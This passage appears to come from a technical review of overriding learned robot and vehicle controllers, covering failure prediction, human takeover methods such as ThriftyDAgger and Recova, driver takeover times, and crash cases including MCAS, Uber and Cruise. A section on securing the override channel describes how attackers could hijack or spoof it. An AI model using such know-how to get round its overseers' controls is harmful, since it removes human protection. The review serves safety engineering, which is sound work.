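Predicting a failure early and accurately is of little use if no available correction works. In *Predictable Before Action, Resistant to Correction*, cited by Shen and colleagues, Soddy, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) predicted the MemoryVLA policy's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved its success rate. Similarly, in RESCUE, about half of OpenVLA-OFT's failures could not be rescued from any saved state with the options tested.

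Overrides might work better if the correction matched the likely failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a system that pauses the policy and chooses a response based on the predicted type of failure. If the robot seems likely to choose the wrong target or misplace an object, the system moves the gripper slightly towards the destination. For a failed grasp, it moves the gripper sideways. For other failures, the policy makes a new plan. The policy resumes after any of these responses.

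### Where the studies agree and what simulation leaves out

Detecting trouble was not the main obstacle in any of these studies. RoboHarness-Zero's supervisor intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that neither it nor the policy alone could complete. A perfect critic would have helped the language agents only modestly, and the alarms in RESCUE often came when the task would have failed under either option.

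They also suggest that policies have more to gain from intervention when they fail often. But a weak policy may lack the skill to continue after a handover. On the same 50 scenes, RoboHarness-Zero rescued 30% of the failures of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the strongest of the five policies, but only 10% to 17% of the others' failures. The researchers had developed the rules with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which may also explain part of the difference.

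All these results come from simulations, where researchers can copy a state exactly. On a real robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand, and small differences in their positions add noise to every pair. Huang and colleagues' tests on a real arm, for example, compared separate sets of 20 runs rather than matched pairs.

Simulation can also hide the problems a slow controller would cause. RoboHarness-Zero made an average of 71 requests to GPT-6 Astra per run, and waiting for the replies took 87% of the running time. A simulator can pause during the wait, but in a real kitchen a pan would keep heating. The runs averaged only 57 seconds of simulated motion.

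RESCUE does not count physical damage. Suppose each failure also caused damage as bad as one reset, and a perfect detector prevented all of it. By the same calculation, the detector for OpenVLA-OFT could then interrupt about 14% of successful runs, instead of 3%, before doing more harm than good. Acting on an alarm may therefore be worthwhile to prevent an injury even when it would not save time.

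These tests are also too small to measure rare accidents. Even if 200 real runs had no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

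## Studies with people as the controller

A person can often solve problems that a braking routine cannot, but is slower to respond and less consistent. The person may be looking elsewhere when the override starts and must understand the situation before acting. Skill varies between people, and every override interrupts whatever else they were doing.

### LazyDAgger and the cost of a switch

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

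B = L × C + D,

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the person takes, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve the same 20 actions as two takeovers of ten. But if a switch takes as long as five actions, the short takeovers cost 120 units of time and the long ones only 40.

LazyDAgger builds on DAgger, a 2011 algorithm that trains a robot on an expert's actions in the states the robot itself reaches. SafeDAgger, which came between the two, gave a person control when a classifier predicted that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. It used the same prediction to decide when to return control to the robot, and often returned it too early.

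LazyDAgger keeps this trigger but changes the release condition. The policy continues to propose actions while the person is in charge, so the system can measure the difference between the policy's actions and the person's instead of predicting it. In tests on simulated walking robots, with a program rather than a person as the supervisor, the threshold for returning control was a half or a tenth of the threshold for calling the supervisor. LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger in these tests.

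A person supervised the tests on a real robot, which had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. The policy was frozen, and each method had ten trials. With LazyDAgger, the robot succeeded eight times and control switched 21 times. With SafeDAgger, it succeeded twice and control switched 53 times. The two thresholds were equal here, so the improvement probably came from measuring the difference directly.

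The person took more actions with LazyDAgger (43 compared with 34), but the total burden was lower if each switch took longer than about 0.3 actions. In both failed trials, the system did not call the person even though the robot's action was badly wrong. Gao and colleagues warn that although fewer interventions can reduce costs, withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or leave its task unfinished.

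### ThriftyDAgger's tests for calling and returning

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaced the trigger with two separate tests, one for novelty and one for risk. Novelty is the variation among the actions from five versions of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. Risk is 1 minus the policy's estimated chance of completing the task from the current state, with a slight discount for time.

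| | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a person if | The predicted difference between the robot's and the person's actions is at least β_H | Novelty exceeds δ_h or risk exceeds β_h |
| Returns control if | The measured difference is below β_R | The measured difference is below δ_r and risk is below β_r |
| How designers set the thresholds | By trial and error | From a target rate of requests and past data |

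When its target rate for calling a person is 1%, ThriftyDAgger calls one if novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of the states the robot has visited. It returns control to the policy only when risk is below its median and the person's and policy's actions differ by less than their average difference in states where the person has acted. The risk test estimates the policy's own chance of success from the current state, which is what matters most at a handover.

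The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that threads a ring over a cylinder. After training, the policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 runs, but in only 49 when they removed either the novelty test or the risk test. LazyDAgger's policy succeeded in 48 runs. HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and decides when to take over, produced a policy that succeeded in 57.

Part of ThriftyDAgger's lead may come from extra training data. During training, the person supplied about 4,150 actions with ThriftyDAgger, 1,700 with HG-DAgger and 1,000 with LazyDAgger. In a block-stacking task, HG-DAgger again needed fewer human actions than ThriftyDAgger, and its policy did slightly better, with 56 successes to 52.

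### Ten people and three robots

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people, aged 18 to 37, to supervise three simulated robots at once. The participants tried four methods, each for 350 steps, in random order. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously. With the other three methods, they played a memory card game and turned to a robot when a chime sounded. The table shows averages per session.

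| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with LazyDAgger, and the participants found 58% more pairs in their game. Participants reported less mental effort and frustration with these two methods than with the others. They found it hard to follow three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger interrupted the game too often.

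Even with ThriftyDAgger and only three robots, participants spent more than half of their time controlling robots (an average of 365 seconds of a 626-second session).

Sessions of about ten minutes with ten people cannot show how well someone would respond late in a long shift. In the simulator, a supervised robot moved only after the person pressed a key, so a slow reaction could not cause an accident.

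### Recova

In both methods, the person is the only source of help. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (October 2026), in *Recova*, added a second learned policy that tries to repair the scene before the system calls anyone. On a real robot, it works as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, a vision-language model compares recent camera images with the starting scene and decides whether the task policy needs help.
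2. If the task policy has stalled but the scene is intact, a person demonstrates the task.
3. If something has fallen or moved out of place, the recovery policy has up to 50 seconds to fix it. A person takes over if the recovery policy fails or has not been trained for the problem.
4. After a successful repair, the robot returns to its usual starting posture and the task policy begins a new attempt.

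Returning to the starting posture takes time, but it lets the task policy resume from a familiar position. The monitor takes a median of 4.5 seconds to respond, and the task policy keeps acting while it does. A mistake made just after a check can therefore continue for about 15 seconds. That may be acceptable when the robot handles game tiles, but not when it works next to a person.

The researchers tracked human takeovers over four rounds of training on one task, drawing a mahjong tile. A person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. The decline is hard to attribute to chance, but with only seven episodes in the fourth round, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about 35%.

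In a separate 14-minute session, one operator supervised four robot stations. The task policy finished 22 of the 31 episodes on its own. The operator was in control for 11% of the stations' combined time, or about 6 of 56 station-minutes, and so spent roughly 44% of the session controlling a robot. At this rate, one person could supervise at most about nine stations, even if no two ever needed help at the same time.

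Across four tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after training on the collected data. Adding the recovery policy raised it to 87.5%. This second increase is eight more successes in 80 trials, which could be due to chance.

### How corrections become training data

A human correction can serve as a demonstration of what the robot should have done. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger train the policy only on the actions the person chose. ThriftyDAgger uses the robot's own steps only to improve its estimate of risk. During training, LazyDAgger adds small random errors to the person's movements but records the intended actions, which provides examples of good actions in a wider range of states.

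Liu and colleagues sort their data by purpose. The task policy learns from its own successful runs and from human demonstrations of the task. The recovery policy learns from human repairs and from its own repairs that pass a visual check. The failed attempt before a takeover stays in the log, but neither policy trains on it.

The moments before a takeover matter because they usually contain the mistake. Suppose the parcel robot drifts towards a wall for two seconds before a nurse grabs the joystick. If the robot imitates the whole episode, it learns to drift. If it imitates only the correction, it learns to steer away from the wall, but the data doesn't mark the drift as a mistake. A slow reaction makes this worse because the takeover comes long after the error began.

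In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use a method called RECAP that can also learn from the mistake. They developed it at the company Physical Intelligence for tasks such as folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. A second network, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete. RECAP compares this estimate before and after a short stretch of actions.

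For example, suppose the value function estimates that 200 steps remain. If the estimate is 140 after 50 steps, the robot has gained 10 steps on the original estimate. If the robot has instead dropped the box and the estimate is 260, it has lost 110 steps. RECAP labels an action positive if this score exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and when deployed it receives the positive label as input.

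RECAP always labels human corrections as positive, which assumes that the person acted well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts' corrections vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. To improve details such as speed, they rely on the robot's own attempts.

Corrections may also make some mistakes look less serious than they are. The value function learns from how each episode ended, including episodes that a person rescued. If people always pick up a dropped box quickly, dropping it appears to delay the task by only a few steps, even if the policy could never have picked the box up alone.

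For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. The comparison does not include a version trained without corrections, so it is unclear what the corrections contributed. In a test of folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, the policy reached 97% success with no corrections.

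### How long drivers need to take over

The robot studies largely avoid the problem of delay by letting the robot wait, but research on partly automated cars measures the delay. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about drivers who must take over when the automation reaches its limits. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

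In one cited analysis of 520 cases from the literature, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At a steady 10 m/s, the vehicle in the braking example would travel 27 m in the average time and then need another 10 m to stop. The distribution has a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed for the average driver would leave many people too little time. Simulator results can differ substantially from those in real cars.

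Many experiments give drivers seven seconds between the request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. Some studies in the review found that this is too short for drivers to understand the situation properly. Drivers also need time after their first input to steady the car and avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that studies recommend with the takeover times they measured. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning times left them another six seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 240 m in these two periods combined.

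Drivers may take a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it, so Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a suitable margin. They expect results to improve with more warning up to a point and then slowly get worse, but they have not yet measured this.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites research in which some warning designs made drivers react faster but drive less well. Studies of driving quality are hard to compare because researchers use many different measures, which can conflict. For example, braking hard may keep the car farther from the obstacle, but it is abrupt and uncomfortable.

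In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory was the most important predictor of whether drivers avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Test participants may be better prepared than ordinary drivers. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested young, experienced and highly attentive drivers in real vehicles, and presents their takeover times as relatively short reference values.

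### What carries over to learned agents

The general pattern should apply to people who supervise robots and other learned agents. Some people will respond much more slowly than average, and a person's first input does not mean they have full control. People may also start to ignore requests that come too early or too often.

The times themselves are unlikely to carry over from driving to other systems. A driver takes over a familiar machine from the driver's seat, while a robot operator may have to walk across a room or use an unfamiliar joystick. Someone taking over from a language agent may first need to read what it has done so far.

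Unlike a car at 100 km/h, however, many robot arms and language agents can wait for a person to take over. When waiting is safe, a slow takeover mainly delays the task. Otherwise, an automatic backup has to keep the system safe until the person is ready. A safety proof can account for a known maximum delay, but people's reaction times have no reliable maximum.

The driver studies also examine only the switch from automation to a person, not whether the automation could continue from wherever the driver leaves the car. ThriftyDAgger and Recova provide more relevant evidence on that question, because in both the policy has to resume after someone helps it.

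## Records of aircraft and road vehicles

Much of the evidence from vehicles in service concerns overrides of human pilots, or of driving software that engineers partly wrote by hand, so it is of little use for judging how a learned policy performs after it regains control. It is more useful for understanding when a controller should step in and what happens when the controller acts on wrong information.

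### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) briefly takes control from the pilot to keep the aircraft from flying into the ground. Pilots can crash an undamaged aircraft when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

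Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how the system works:

1. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, including the delay before the aircraft responds.
2. It scans a digital terrain map ahead of the aircraft and records the highest point at each distance.
3. It compares the path with the terrain, allowing for errors in both.
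4. At the last moment when a recovery is still possible, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity.

A fixed minimum height would be a poor trigger. At a constant 250 m/s, a 5-g pull-up from a 30-degree dive loses about 210 m of height, and one from a 60-degree dive loses about 750 m, not counting the time needed to roll level. A trigger at 750 m would interrupt the shallower dive more than four seconds too early.

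Skoog's team measured safety margins as "available reaction time", which is how much later the recovery could have started and still succeeded. The test plan started with margins of at least four seconds and reduced them in steps to no less than 1.5 seconds.

The recovery ends in a wings-level climb, from which a pilot can easily continue flying. The pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog notes, or start the same recovery manually when disoriented. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who passed out under high g-forces and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up. The climb gives an unconscious pilot time to wake up, but a pilot must still fly the aircraft after the recovery.

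Skoog lists the design rules in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, so it acts only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Second, it must not interfere with the pilot. Third, it must prevent collisions.

The system's purpose, avoiding ground collisions, comes last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and then it can't protect them, as FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains. An unnecessary pull-up can also distract or disorient the pilot. The problem is not fully solved. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to needless activation, and they present a barrier-function filter that adapts to the aircraft's flight conditions.

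The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Both pages are undated, so the higher figure may include a later case.

Each "save" relies on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This judgement is more convincing because the system triggers late than it would be if the system intervened early. In the first save, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep attack dive a split second before impact.

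Engineers might switch off a controller that overrides a learned policy needlessly, even though the policy itself will not. Needless overrides can also leave the policy in states missing from its training data. After an override, a pilot usually understands what happened and can choose a new course, whereas a frozen policy may resume the same dive. The last-moment trigger applies more directly to learned policies, because it leaves the policy in control for as long as recovery remains possible. Like the switching tests in the safety proofs, it depends on predicting the recovery accurately.

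### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX could also act against the pilots' wishes. It activated when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. It then pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. After MCAS responded to false readings, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

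FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of its review, explains how the override kept recurring. MCAS used a single sensor's reading. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots could move the stabiliser back with an electric switch. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so limiting each override did not limit their combined effect. For example, if each command moves the stabiliser by 2 units and the pilots move it back by 1.5, it is 5 units out of position after ten cycles. In the real aircraft, repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the control surface they normally use to raise or lower the nose.

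Flight data described by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) show more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in about six minutes of the Lion Air flight. The crew countered each one, but did not fully counter the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the nose pitched down four times, and the crew could not recover from the last, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

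According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors. The replacement sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed. The 737 MAX was also supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

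Boeing changed both the trigger and the limits on the override:

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, with protection against a faulty reading |
| Repeated action | Possible five seconds after each pilot correction | Once per high-angle event |
| Condition for acting again | The pilot releases the switch and the reading is still high | The angle first returns to a low value |
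| Total effect | Commands could add up | Stops while the pilots still have enough elevator control |

Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands. The FAA required that safe flight after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The original design had relied on the crew's response. The crews in the two accidents faced several alarms at once, and NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said they did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

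Overrides of learned policies should also require an independent sensor and a limit on their total effect. A frozen policy may be even worse than a pilot at escaping a cycle of repeated overrides, because it cannot detect that the controller is faulty. If it responds to each override in the same way, the cycle can continue indefinitely.

Allowing only one activation per event works for fewer systems. The vehicle whose policy always accelerates needs repeated braking overrides to avoid the wall, so it would crash if limited to one. The restriction was workable for MCAS because MCAS was a handling aid, and a wrong activation was more dangerous than a missed one.

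### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's developmental driving software, with a person in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber had disabled one automatic override and delayed another.

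The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which system should take priority if both sent commands.

Uber's self-driving software could brake by itself, but it waited one second after detecting an emergency. During this delay, called "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

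| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar first detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The person begins to steer |
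| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The software discarded an object's previous positions each time its classification changed, so it never correctly predicted the woman's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An override that used the same predictions could not have started much earlier.

Even after the delay, the software did not brake hard. It was designed to use maximum braking only to prevent a collision altogether, not to reduce the speed of impact, and by then nothing within its limits could prevent the collision.

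Besides the one-second delay, the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. At that limit of 5 m/s³, the software would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s² from a steady speed. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking within the build-up limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 to 35 mph, compared with less than 20 mph if maximum braking had been applied at once.

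In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are probably optimistic, but they are still good evidence that disabling the system removed useful protection.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. A mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and oversight, and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

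Uber later kept Volvo's emergency braking on, moved its own radars to different frequencies and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority. Uber also removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and used maximum braking even when that could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

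This case is closer to overriding a learned policy than the aircraft cases are, because a backup would have had to override an automated driver. An existing safety system is of little use if the policy's designers switch it off to avoid conflicts. If two systems can both brake, they need a rule for which one takes priority before testing begins. In a Simplex design, the monitor provides that rule.

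### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove forward with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes.

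The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and stopped about 1.8 seconds later. Within a tenth of a second, it began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before its final stop, 8.8 seconds after the first impact.

Exponent identified two errors behind the manoeuvre:

- **The wrong type of collision.** Just before impact, the sensors that track objects for the collision system could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software concluded that the car had hit something with its side. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a move to the outermost lane.
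- **The wrong lane boundary.** The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map showed otherwise.

If the software had avoided either error, the car would probably have stayed where it was. A separate fault check ended the manoeuvre after the pedestrian's body made one of the wheels slip. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

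It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, using details from Exponent's report, argues that it could have stopped in time by braking as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet ahead and the car was moving at 18.4 mph. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², or about 6.9 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and good brakes on a dry road can achieve either.

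Exponent and Koopman agree that the second movement was a mistake. Exponent states that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Here the same automated system produced both the normal driving and the manoeuvre that replaced it, so the manoeuvre relied on the same faulty picture of the surroundings when that picture was least reliable. A backup controller for a learned policy has the same weakness if it depends on the policy's perception. After a collision, a car should remain stationary until something other than the original software confirms that it can move safely.

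### Minimal-risk stops and remote staff

The pull-over was an attempt to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the name is an overstatement, because the risk need not be as low as possible. Pulling over makes a car less likely to block traffic or an ambulance than stopping in its lane, but the car has to keep driving while something is wrong.

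Cruise's response to a fault depended on how well the car could still drive:

| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Continues for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually under the secondary system and steers away from places such as intersections |
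| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

At the last three levels, the car shifts into "Park" and staff collect it. These responses are therefore closer to shutdowns than temporary overrides.

Remote staff can sometimes resolve a problem without going to the vehicle. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes the vehicle in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice and the software still drives. An assistant might advise, for example, whether it is safe to go round a blocked lane. Remote assistance is less affected by a slow connection, but it relies on the software to carry out the advice safely.

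Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona who did not watch each car continuously. After the collision they connected within five seconds, but the car started moving again in less than two. Even an operator who understood the scene immediately could not have stopped the manoeuvre from starting. The driver studies show that people also need time to take over, so a remote check is useful only if the car waits for an answer.

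Koopman recommends this kind of wait after any detected collision and argues that the car should at least have needed remote staff's permission to move. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen a quicker response because the public had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. Waiting does little harm if the car has only brushed a kerb, and in this case it might have spared the pedestrian severe injuries.

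Permission is useful only if the person giving it can see the hazard. About three minutes after the collision, the car sent the remote staff a 14-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. Emergency workers reached the car about five minutes later and used its communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still. The release condition may therefore need to require approval from people at the scene.

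Some rules assign part of this decision to a person. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot continue by itself. This makes a person responsible for the release, but it does not guarantee that the driving software can handle the situation after approval.

### False triggers

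Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, even though its solution was dangerous. US regulators have investigated complaints that automatic emergency braking activated on clear roads, and manufacturers have recalled some cars for this problem.

Needless activations can outnumber useful ones even if a system detects every real hazard. Suppose a car meets a genuine emergency once every 100,000 miles and its sensors falsely detect one every 10,000 miles. Ten of every eleven activations would be needless. Whether the system is still worthwhile depends on how the harm from a needless stop compares with the harm from a missed emergency.

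A fixed delay reduces false alarms but slows the response to every real emergency. Requiring two independent sensors to agree can reduce false alarms with less delay, but the system may then fail to respond to a hazard that only one sensor detects. The right compromise also depends on speed. After Uber removed its delay, it reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The result might not hold at 45 mph, the speed limit for its earlier tests.

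People can also cause false triggers deliberately. In published tests, researchers have made driver-assistance systems brake by using fake obstacles, such as projected images and false sensor signals. In such cases, the controller responded as designed to an obstacle that did not exist.

When an override of a learned policy triggers falsely, it will usually do less harm if it only brakes along the intended path, as in the robot tests, than if it swerves around an obstacle that isn't there.

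### Securing the override channel

Safety proofs for overrides hold whatever the policy does, but they assume that the external controller behaves correctly. The override channel, the connection that carries the controller's commands, therefore has more authority than the policy. An attacker who gains access to it can bypass the protection against bad policies.

The vehicle first has to authenticate each command by checking that it comes from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered it. It also has to check that the command is recent, because a genuine instruction to pull over could be dangerous if an attacker recorded it and sent it again an hour later. Permissions can be narrower than full control, letting a remote assistant tell a car to stay stopped but not make it accelerate.

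Authentication does not prevent a legitimate controller from acting on false sensor data. On the 737 MAX, the correct computer issued the commands, but it relied on a wrong sensor reading. A fake obstacle likewise reaches the braking system through the vehicle's own sensors. A separate monitor therefore has to compare independent measurements and limit how far or how often the controller can act. Unusually frequent overrides may indicate an attack, a faulty sensor or a policy that has deteriorated.

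The vehicle must also respond safely when the channel fails. If it stops whenever it loses contact, anyone who can jam the signal can stop it, but if it ignores the loss, no one can intervene remotely. A local backup that needs no network connection partly avoids this conflict, much like the restart-based design in which the trusted controller runs with outside connections switched off. Remote staff can then advise the vehicle, but emergency braking does not depend on them.

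Records of each override help investigators distinguish these causes afterwards. They should include the sensor readings, the command and its sender, the policy's proposed action, and the reason for the release. Without the proposed action, investigators can't easily judge whether the override helped.

### Missing denominators and selective reporting

A count of saves or crashes is hard to interpret without a denominator, the number of times one could have happened. The 11 aircraft that Auto GCAS is credited with saving are strong evidence that it can save lives, but they do not show how often it activated needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. Skoog also mentions more than 2,500 automatic recoveries during research flights, but most were tests rather than emergencies, so they do not supply the denominator.

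Miles driven are often the wrong denominator for judging an override. Quinn Emanuel described the October 2023 crash as Cruise's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. A single event is weak evidence even of the injury rate, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. To judge the pull-over manoeuvre, Cruise would need to know how many times its cars had tried to move after a collision and how many of those movements were safe.

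Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The Uber cars may have braked needlessly, or they may have been waiting at traffic lights. Knowing how many hard stops the cars made, and how many were necessary, would help to separate these explanations.

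Companies may also leave out important facts. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road-safety regulator did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly.

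Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. But its lawyers worked for Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and did not interview the officials. Smith (2024) notes that their report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those at General Motors. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present the company as favourably as possible. The technical account is still useful because it includes several facts that reflect badly on Cruise's software.

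Accident investigations and manufacturers' success counts also tend to be biased in opposite directions, because investigators study overrides that failed or never happened, while manufacturers publicise the ones that worked. Neither source covers the many routine cases in which an override made little difference. A fleet that logged every override would give much better evidence of how often control returned safely.
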